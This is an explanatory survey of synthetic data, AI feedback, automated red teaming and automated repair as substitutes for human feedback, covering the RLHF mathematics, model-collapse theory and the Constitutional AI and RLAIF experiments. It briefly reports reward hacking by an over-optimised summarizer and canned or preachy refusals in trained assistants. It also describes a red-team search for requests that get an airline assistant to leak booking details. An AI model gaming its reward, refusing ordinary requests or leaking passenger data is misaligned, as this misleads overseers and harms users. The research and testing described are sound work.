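# Synthetic data, adversarial testing and automated repair as substitutes for human feedback in improving AI models

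## What human feedback does in training, and three substitutes for it

Human feedback consists of the example answers, rankings of outputs, corrections and failure reports that people supply to train or fix an AI model. Developers used it to turn language models from programs that continue a text into assistants that answer questions, and at first they had no other good source. Machines now do much of this work. Models write training examples and judge answers, attack programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and automated procedures fix some of the failures. Whether a machine can replace a person depends on which part of the person's work it takes over. Those parts are easiest to see in the training procedure that made human feedback standard.

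### How people's judgments get into a model

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). It predicts the next token from the ones before it and produces a whole passage by repeating that step (Lambert, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, 2026). Developers first train the model to do this on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model contains many facts but has no particular tendency to respond to a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a strong pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a convention on new plant varieties.

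The starting point for fixing this was OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained its pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This is called supervised fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a small, chosen set of examples.

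Imitation needs someone to write the ideal answer, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. So the contractors also ranked outputs, between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers breaks down into 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

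P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the rater chose A, this pair adds −ln 0.73, or 0.31, to the training loss. If the rater chose B, it adds 1.31, and training changes the scores more.

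The last step needs no new human labels. The policy, which is the model in training, writes answers to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. That gives the procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its core objective, as the statisticians Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set it out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, is

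expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. If the same two answers are the only ones possible, the starting model gives each half the time, and β is 1, then an unchanged policy gets an average reward of 1.5 with no penalty. A policy that always gives A gets a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 0.69, which leaves 1.31, so it does worse than no training. The best policy gives A 73% of the time and nets 1.62. With β at 0.1, the penalty for drifting is much smaller, and the best policy gives A almost every time.

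The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. OpenAI had seen what happens when the penalty is too weak in an earlier project on summarizing Reddit posts, for which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports over 64,000 human comparisons. OpenAI's account of that project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes a post by a man of 28 asking whether he is too old to start gymnastics. A policy that OpenAI had pushed too hard against the reward model described him as a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea, full of swear words, to change some unnamed policy. The usual term for this is reward hacking, which means that the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

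Within its limits, the method worked very well. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply learned its own raters' quirks. Developers have since simplified the procedure. Direct preference optimization, for example, uses the same human preference pairs but trains the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model.

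### Four jobs

The word "feedback" covers several different jobs that people did for InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers specified what they wanted by writing the labelling instructions and settling awkward cases in a shared chat room. Contractors wrote example answers and judged the model's own. Once a model is in use, most reports of failures come from customers, who press a thumbs-down button or complain. Ouyang and colleagues also suggested paying labellers to search for the model's worst behavior and adding what they found to the training data.

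OpenAI said in 2020 that RLHF can train a model toward a well-defined behavior but cannot determine what that behavior should be. The same is true of anything that replaces the human raters.

### Why developers look for substitutes

The most obvious reason to replace human feedback is its cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference judgment costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Experts cost even more, as PYMNTS reports in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang estimates that data labelling for the leading models of 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much in total as the marginal computing used to train them. The estimate relies on publicly reported costs and is surely rough, but it would have to be far too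 high for human data to be a minor expense.

Collecting human feedback also takes time. Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data as costing about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the buyer discarding more of the early batches while the two sides work out what counts as a good answer. Preference pairs are most useful when their answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so slow deliveries become less useful as the model changes.

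Human judgments are also inconsistent and sometimes biased. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data cannot show where raters would have disagreed on those. Some errors are systematic. OpenAI's summary raters tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models converged on the longest ones allowed. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise but more bias. If that is right, switching to AI labels trades random errors, which average out with more data, for consistent errors, which do not. The length example suggests that human data have little bias only in comparison with AI data.

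Some answers are too hard for raters to judge. OpenAI gave the example of questions that a person could check only after long research. A hurried rater will tend to reward an answer that looks right. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the people who do this work, chatbots trained on such ratings got good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable for much real use.

### The three substitutes

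Consider an airline that runs a customer-service assistant.

The airline wants a small, cheap model to answer questions about lost luggage. Instead of asking its staff to write examples, it has a larger model write several thousand customer questions with replies, and trains the small model on those. The examples are synthetic data, which Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, defines as training data that another AI model generated at least in part. The larger model could also pick the better of two replies, which developers call AI feedback. Anthropic made this method widely known with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. According to Lambert, both methods began to work only with models of about GPT-4's ability, because earlier ones were too unreliable to write or supervise the data. Synthetic datasets have also grown, from about 10 million tokens in Stanford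 Alpaca (2023) to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025).

Automated red teaming uses a program or model to search for inputs that make a model fail. The airline uses it next to check whether strangers can get the assistant to give out a passenger's booking details. A program writes thousands of versions of a request for the details, some claiming to come from the passenger's spouse and others from a travel agent, and records every version that succeeds.

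The third substitute, automated repair, is any procedure that finds and applies a fix with little or no human work on the particular failure. If the assistant keeps quoting last year's baggage allowance, for example, a program can collect the faulty conversations, draft a change to the assistant's instructions, and rerun a set of old test conversations. It keeps the change if the error is gone and nothing else has broken. Repair can also happen during training. Lambert describes how the software company Cursor had a judge model check its coding model's attempts against a list of common bugs. When the judge found one, it inserted a hint into the text, and Cursor then trained the model to write without the hint what it would have written with it.

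| Job | Who does it in the human version | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what is wanted | Researchers who write the instructions | None of the three; machines apply principles and tests that people choose |
| Showing good answers | Contractors who write demonstrations | Synthetic data |
| Judging answers | Contractors who rank outputs | Synthetic data in the form of AI feedback, or a program's check where one exists |
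| Reporting failures in use | Users and testers, with engineers to make the fix | Automated red teaming to find the failure, automated repair to fix it |

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, answers can be checked automatically, without human judgment. A unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right one, can accept or reject a model's code. An answer key does the same for a mathematics problem. The reward is then 1 or 0, and no reward model is needed. Lambert counts training on such "verifiable rewards" as the newest of the main methods for turning a pretrained model into a finished one. A check can also produce preference pairs, by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one.

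Liu and colleagues explain that a checker gives a much cleaner signal than human raters, but successes may be rare, and a policy learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A checker also measures only the properties it tests, so code can pass every test and still be unreadable or unsafe. For this reason, they treat verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF and not a replacement for it.

The checks can also be wrong. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on companies that sell training data, notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark with automatic checking. A spot check of 138 of its problems had found substantive faults in 59.4% of them.

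No program can establish whether most work, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement, is good, so AI companies have been paying professionals to write down what makes it good. 凤凰网 describes one of them, a former content marketer who had lost work to ChatGPT. She joined several hundred people who invented questions that users might ask, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, but an AI judge can apply such a list to any number of new answers.

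This helps to explain why spending on people has risen even as the substitutes spread. Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. The figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. 虎嗅 reports that buyers now want tasks, practice environments and verifiers more than labels, so people are doing less of the judging and more of the work of defining what the judge should look for.

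### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem is certain only for the simplified model it describes. For instance, statisticians can use the classical results on Bradley-Terry scores to judge how far to trust an estimate when the items being compared are fixed. Liu and colleagues point out that in RLHF the policy keeps generating new answers to compare, so the guarantees do not carry over directly. Proofs about model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when developers repeatedly train models on model output, also rest on assumptions that a real training pipeline may not meet.

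A controlled experiment can establish a cause because it changes one thing and holds the rest constant. When Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had learned only from demonstrations, raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, and its additional training on human preferences is the obvious explanation. The result may not hold for other languages or other groups of people, since over 96% of the dataset was in English and a few dozen contractors supplied the preferences.

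Developers publish training recipes for complete models they have released, often built at a scale that no academic experiment reaches. These recipes show that a given combination can work, but seldom which part of it mattered, and they omit many details. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

Only reports from production show how a substitute performs with real users, who do things no tester thought of. But companies choose what to publish, and their reports often lack a comparison group. If complaints fall in the week after an automated repair, the repair may have worked, or the customers who had the problem may have given up.

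## Theory: repeated training on generated data and imperfect checkers

Theorists cannot yet prove much about a full language model that trains on its own output, so they study far simpler models, such as a bell curve or a straight line fitted to data. Their results seem to conflict. Some prove that repeated training on generated data ruins a model, while others prove that the damage stays small. The results differ mostly because the theorists make different assumptions about the data, especially about whether the errors in generated data are random or all in the same direction.

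### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose a program learns the distribution of adult heights from a sample of 100 people. True heights follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance (the standard deviation squared) is 100 cm². The program computes the mean and variance of its sample and draws 100 new heights from a bell curve with that mean and variance. Then it discards the real heights, fits a new curve to the generated ones, and repeats the process.

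The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean sits closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the fitted variance comes out slightly low on average. With n samples,

expected fitted variance = (1 − 1/n) × variance of the curve that produced the samples

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the expected variance, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99^100). This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm instead of 10 cm.

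A typical run does worse than the average. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a few lucky runs pull the average up, while the median run keeps only about 13% of the variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes the more general point that an average over infinitely many runs can miss a collapse that is very likely in any one of them. This matters in practice because a developer trains only a few generations of a model, once each.

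Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which stops the expected variance from shrinking. But the median run still keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts. The first refit moves it by about 1 cm in a random direction, and later refits move it again with no tendency to return it to its original value. After 100 rounds its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 10 cm.

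In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved a version of this result and brought the subject wide attention. In their theorem, the variance shrinks to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

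Early collapse is the more practical worry. If one in 1,000 of an airline's luggage questions is about a cello, a sample of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing no cello questions. If it contains none, a model that reproduces the sample exactly will never generate one, and neither will any model trained on its output.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each new model on text generated by the previous one. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. This damage is noticeable but far less than the complete collapse in the theorem, which concerns infinitely many rounds. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, the loss in performance was minor.

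### Replacing data or adding to it

The program in the height example throws away its data after every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if it keeps them. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from T real examples. Each later model learns from answers that earlier models generated, with fresh random noise added. If E is the first model's error, then after n rounds

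error when new data replace old = E × n

error when data accumulate = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always below 1.65 × E

The noise from round i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data. Because the error is squared, that noise adds only 1/i² to it, and the total over all rounds is finite. Under replacement, the noise from every round adds to the error in full.

Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, which could be why it helps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore analyzed an intermediate case, in which each round replaces all the data with a purely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been. The error then never stops growing, but it grows slowly, roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n after n rounds.

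| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error, calculated from the formulas of Gerstgrasser and colleagues.*

They saw the same pattern when they pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. Replacement raised the error on test stories, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it. Replacement did damage faster at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model stick to its most likely words. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which also favors likely continuations, so some of the damage they measured may come from that choice. With an image generator trained on faces, the error rose even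 under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared.

The first disagreement is about whether the original data stay in the training set. Text scraped from the web mostly stays, because old pages remain when new ones appear. A developer who regenerates a whole fine-tuning dataset from their latest model each round is much closer to replacing the original data.

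Keeping the old data limits the damage, but improving on the first model requires new real data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, returned to the bell curve and let every new batch contain some real samples, which the program cannot tell from the generated ones. They found that the fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if the share of the whole pool that is newly added real data, summed over all rounds, grows without limit.

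Any fixed share of real data in each batch, even 1%, meets this condition. With batches of equal size, the share can fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. The curve still converges if the share shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of rounds, but not if it shrinks like 1/√t.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. The estimate of the mean improves as fast as it would with real data alone as long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, but it improves more slowly beyond that. Their equations imply that when 90% of each batch is synthetic, halving the mean squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for real data alone. A developer who runs only a few rounds would see almost no progress. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), which analyzes the problem geometrically, also concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier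 work implied.

### Errors that lean the same way

In these models the generated data contain random errors around an earlier model's estimate. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, considered data that are wrong in a consistent way. Their developer trains once, on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones whose labels follow a slightly wrong rule. In the simplest case,

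error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the random noise in the labels, p the synthetic share, and c² the size of the mistake in the synthetic rule. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at p²c² however much data the developer collects in the same proportions. Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve this either, because the best weight for them approaches zero as the dataset grows.

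Dohmatob and colleagues correctly stress that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause this collapse, but the effect can be small. If σ² and c² are both 1, then 1% synthetic data puts the floor at 0.0001, and the ordinary error from limited data is larger than that until the developer has 10,000 examples per input. With 10% synthetic data the floor is 0.01, and the ordinary error falls to that level at 100 examples per input. A small share of mediocre synthetic data therefore limits only projects with a great deal of data.

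The conflict with Gerstgrasser and colleagues comes from c². In their analysis, the mistakes in the synthetic data come from the first model's estimation error, which shrinks as the original real dataset grows. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the mistake has a fixed size. *Strong Model Collapse* therefore fits a developer whose generator has a consistent fault, such as using an outdated version of the airline's baggage rules.

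New real data may also fail to offset a consistent error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that produce a picture by removing noise step by step. Even when the models get a fixed share of new real samples in every round, the error from stopping the noise removal early is enough by itself to make them drift away from the real data.

### When keeping the data is not enough

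Bell curves and straight lines are unusually well behaved, so Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, examined how far the favorable results on accumulation extend. Their learner uses maximum likelihood, which means it picks the model that makes its training data most probable. Language models trained on next-token prediction approximately follow this rule. Each round adds n generated samples to the pool and no new real ones.

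They proved that every model in the sequence stays close to the truth, with an error of order 1/√n that does not grow with the number of rounds. The real data can shrink to a negligible share of the pool. Each round needs more samples as training continues, but the increase is only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof also requires that a small change in the model's parameters cause only a small change in the probabilities.

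Without smoothness, training can fail as early as the second model. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a case in which the true data lie evenly between 0 and 1. The first fitted model is almost perfect, but it assigns a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. The chance that at least one of its n generated samples lands there is roughly one in five, no matter how large n is. If one does, the second model can raise the likelihood enormously by placing an extremely tall, narrow spike on that stray value, because the model family includes distributions with such spikes. The second model then moves a substantial part of its probability to a place where no real data exist, even though all the real data are still in the training set.

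Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that the example is artificial. They think neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately, partly because common training techniques keep parameters from growing very large. That expectation is reasonable, but nobody has proved it for a large language model.

### One word for eight things

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance, the loss of rare cases, and a change in how much additional data helps.

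Researchers define collapse differently, so they can disagree about the same result. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator repeatedly on a mixture of real and generated faces, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same figure as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. The same disagreement applies to the theorems. If a program keeps all its data but never gets new real samples, Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say that it avoids collapse because its error is bounded, but it collapses by Turgeman and Tirer's standard because it never reaches the truth.

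In Shumailov and colleagues' theorem, the bell curve loses its variance and also moves infinitely far from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this distance comes entirely from drift in the mean, though a reader of the theorem will naturally assume that the loss of variance causes it.

They conclude that the catastrophic scenarios depend on developers deleting their real data, which companies don't do when pretraining models, and that the loss of rare cases is the serious risk. Two of the four also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are not neutral, but the formulas support their first point. It is useful for developers to measure rare cases separately, because a model can lose the ability to answer any question about cellos while its average error hardly changes.

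### What a checker adds

All these models assume that the developer trains on everything the generator produces. In practice, developers usually filter the output first with a unit test, an answer key or an AI judge. This changes the mathematics because the filter can contain information the generator lacks.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyzed repeated training on verified synthetic data for linear regression. Their verifier has an estimate of the truth, which may be inaccurate, and accepts generated answers that are close enough to that estimate. The developer retrains the model on the accepted answers and repeats the process.

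Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's answers scatter around 8. The verifier accepts more of the high answers than of the low ones, so the next model's answers center on a somewhat higher number. Over several rounds, the average answer rises from 8 to 10 and then to 11, where it stays. Its error falls from 2 to 0 and then rises to 1.

Yi and colleagues proved that this happens in general. In the short term, filtering reduces the model's random error but may add a consistent error, so a round of retraining helps if filtering removes more error than it adds. In the long term, the model converges to the verifier's estimate if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier changes only how quickly the model converges. Without a verifier, retraining does not change the model's estimate on average, because the generated data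 contain no information the model did not already have.

They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and had a verifier keep the most realistic 10% of its output in each of 40 rounds. The generator scored 21.2 on FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. However, the strongest verifier had learned from those 60,000 digits, so information from them reached the generator indirectly.

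In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) found that stricter checking can make the final model worse even with a perfect verifier. They studied a linear model with a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly and accepts every answer within a set distance of the truth. They also found that adding some random noise to the generated answers can make the final model better.

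Noise can help a model improve on subjects where it is consistently wrong. Suppose a model always overestimates the refund for a lost bag by $30, and the verifier allows an error of $10. Without noise, the verifier rejects every answer about refunds, so the model trains only on subjects it already handles well and learns very little. If its answers vary at random, a few refund estimates fall within $10 of the correct amount, and training on those lowers its estimates. Raising a language model's sampling temperature adds this variation, but too much makes most answers useless.

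Strict checking leaves fewer answers to learn from. This does the most harm when the developer updates only some of the model's parameters, a common way to reduce computation. The frozen parameters still contain errors, which disturb the training of the others, and averaging out that disturbance takes many accepted answers. As the developer tightens the check, the final error first falls and then rises. When the developer updates all the parameters and the verifier's tolerance is small compared with the noise, each round shrinks the original error by a constant factor.

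The number of accepted examples should also increase from round to round. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved that if this number stays constant, a model has at least a one-in-four chance of ending up a fixed distance short of the best possible performance, because the random error added in each new round doesn't shrink. Later rounds reduce the errors from earlier ones, so a developer with a fixed budget should use small batches at first and spend most of the budget near the end.

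### Why more labels do not remove bias

Some of an AI judge's errors are random noise, and others are bias, such as a tendency to accept long answers whatever their quality. With N independent labels,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / N

Ten thousand labels nearly eliminate the second term but don't change the first. The theorems above disagree for the same reason. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem, the errors are noise that accumulated data dilute, whereas the errors in *Strong Model Collapse* and the imperfect verifier result involve bias.

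A small number of human labels can measure the bias, and the developer can then subtract it. Suppose the airline's AI judge reads 10,000 of its assistant's replies and accepts 70% of them. Staff check a random 200 of the same replies. Among these, the judge has accepted 20 that the staff reject and rejected 4 that they accept. On balance it has accepted 16 too many out of 200, or 8%. So

corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies − judge's net excess on the checked replies = 70% − 8% = 62%

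The uncertainty has two sources. The judge's rate on 10,000 replies has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The correction comes from only 200 replies. The difference between judge and staff is +1 in 20 of them, −1 in 4 and 0 in the rest. This difference has a variance of 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136, so the correction has a standard error of √(0.1136/200), or about 2.4 points. The combined standard error is still about 2.4 points.

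If the airline used only the 200 human labels, the standard error would be √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 3.4 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so reaching 2.4 points without the judge would take about 400 human labels, twice as many as with it.

The judge's uncorrected figure has a 95% interval of about 69% to 71%, compared with about 57% to 67% for the corrected figure. The uncorrected interval is narrower but centered on a biased estimate, and more AI labels would narrow it further without removing the bias. Pooling the judge's 10,000 labels with the staff's 200 does not help much either. It gives 69.8%, because the human labels make up only 2% of the pool.

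By the same arithmetic, even unlimited AI labels would leave the standard error at 2.4 points unless people checked more replies, and lowering it to 1 point would take over 1,100 human labels. If the AI judge disagreed with the staff on about a quarter of the replies, with errors split equally between the two directions, the correction would be as uncertain as the human labels alone, so the AI labels would add no precision. The checked replies also have to be a random sample. If staff checked only replies that customers had complained about, they would measure the judge's bias on those replies rather than on all replies.

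### Correcting the judge during training

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and survey researchers have used close relatives of it since the 1970s. An acceptance rate is a single number, however, and training a model on preference pairs involves a great many. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, extended the correction to direct preference optimization (DPO). They correct the training loss in the same way as the acceptance rate:

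corrected loss = loss on AI labels − (loss on AI labels − loss on human labels, both measured on the pairs that people judged)

The AI judge first labels every pair that people have already labelled. Suppose that for one of these pairs the judge chose answer A, a person chose answer B, and the policy gives A a 73% chance of being the better one. The pair's loss is 0.31 with the judge's label and 1.31 with the human label. The judge-label loss minus the human-label loss is −1, and subtracting this difference adds 1 to the corrected loss. This penalizes the policy for agreeing with the judge where the judge was wrong, and the penalty accounts for similar errors among the many pairs that no person has seen.

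The human-labelled pairs often come from an older dataset, with answers from a different model. Xia and colleagues therefore give more weight to pairs that the current generator would have been likely to produce. This weighting is probably the method's weakest part in practice, because if the two models write very differently, a few pairs get enormous weights and the correction becomes unstable.

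In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the corrected training did better than mixing the two kinds of label, and it came close to training with clean labels throughout. Some of the "clean" labels came from another model because human ones were unavailable, so those tests show that the correction works but not that people would prefer the result. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports results competitive with fully human-labelled training, using far fewer human labels. It reports the largest gains where the AI labels differed most from human preferences.

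A correction also goes out of date, because it measures the judge's bias on a particular set of answers, and a policy trained against the judge will move towards answers that the judge overrates. People therefore have to keep checking new samples as training proceeds. Their verdicts also have to be right, because the correction moves the judge's verdicts towards theirs. If they prefer longer summaries, as OpenAI's raters did, the corrected policy will learn to write longer ones.

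## Experiments comparing AI preference labels with human ones

An AI judge's bias matters to a developer only if it makes the trained model worse, and the theorems don't quantify this effect in a real language model. Researchers have measured it in two ways. Some train one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then ask people which model gives better answers. Others count how often an AI judge and a person pick the same answer. The second method is much cheaper, but its results are a poor guide to those of the first.

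### Constitutional AI

The best-known early experiment is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company's assistant, trained on human labels, often gave canned refusals to controversial questions because the crowdworkers who labelled its answers had rewarded evasion. In response, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model supply all the labels for harmlessness.

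Anthropic started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. Anthropic then instructed it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy. Instructed to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. The model critiqued and revised its answer to each request four times, each time under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

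Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers almost as well without writing a critique first.

The next stage replaced the human raters with a feedback model. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each provocative request, and the feedback model chose the less harmful one according to another randomly drawn principle. Anthropic trained the reward model on the feedback model's probabilities, such as 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B. Labels of 0 and 1 worked much worse. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

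The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF.

Bai and colleagues' description of the list of principles as the only human oversight is true only of harmlessness. People also supplied the labels that made the starting model helpful, wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests, and prepared example critiques for the model to follow. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles themselves, in what they call an ad hoc way, and suggested that a larger group do so in future.

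Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and chose between their answers. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the model trained with AI harmlessness labels less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels, but the models differed in more than their labels. Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engaged with the request over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The people who labelled the training data had no such instruction, so the test penalized the human-trained model for evasiveness that its labels had rewarded. The human-trained model also started reinforcement learning from a plain pretrained model, without the other model's fine-tuning on revised answers.

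The experiment is better evidence that AI labels are easy to change. After too much training, the policy's answers became preachy, and its replies to harmful requests described the people who sent them as "valid, valued, and cared for". Anthropic rewrote some of the principles to discourage this, and the answers seemed to improve. Removing the bias towards evasion from the human labels would have meant paying people to label the data again.

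### The same training with different labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) ran a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* by training pairs of models that differed in little except the source of their preference labels. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels came from OpenAI's summarization project and Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dialogue comparisons. The AI labels came from the large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the models being trained started as copies of the smallest version.

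Lee and colleagues gave the AI judge each pair of responses twice, once in each order, because the order affected its choice. The large PaLM 2 chose the response in the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest version did so in 56%. They averaged the two sets of probabilities, trained a reward model on the averages and used that model for reinforcement learning. Human raters then ranked the models' answers.

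| Human raters' choice | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-label model over fine-tuned baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human-label model over fine-tuned baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI-label model over human-label model | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

*Win rates from Lee and colleagues.*

Raters had no clear preference between models trained on AI preference labels and models trained on human ones. For harmless dialogue, they judged each answer separately and rated 88% of the AI-label model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label model and 64% for the baseline.

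Adjusting for length makes a large difference for summaries. Both trained models wrote summaries of just over 160 characters, while the baseline's were 132. When Lee and colleagues estimated how raters would have chosen between summaries of equal length, each model's lead over the baseline shrank by more than half. The two models still performed about equally well.

AI feedback also had some influence on the human-label models, because Lee and colleagues used an AI judge, along with their own reading of a dozen examples, to decide which saved version of each policy to test. Neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement on a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, after the length adjustment.

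Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% on held-out summary pairs, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue), but the resulting policies were equally good. Of two prompts tested for the AI judge, the simpler one led to a reward model that predicted human choices better (77.9% against 74.2%). Raters preferred the policy trained with that model only 41% of the time, so choosing the prompt by reward-model accuracy would have led to the worse policy.

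Less accurate AI labels can also train a policy almost as well as more accurate ones. The smallest PaLM 2 model's labels for summaries matched human preferences only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large model's. A policy trained on the small model's labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on the large model's labels, probably because many of the small model's errors were random and averaged out.

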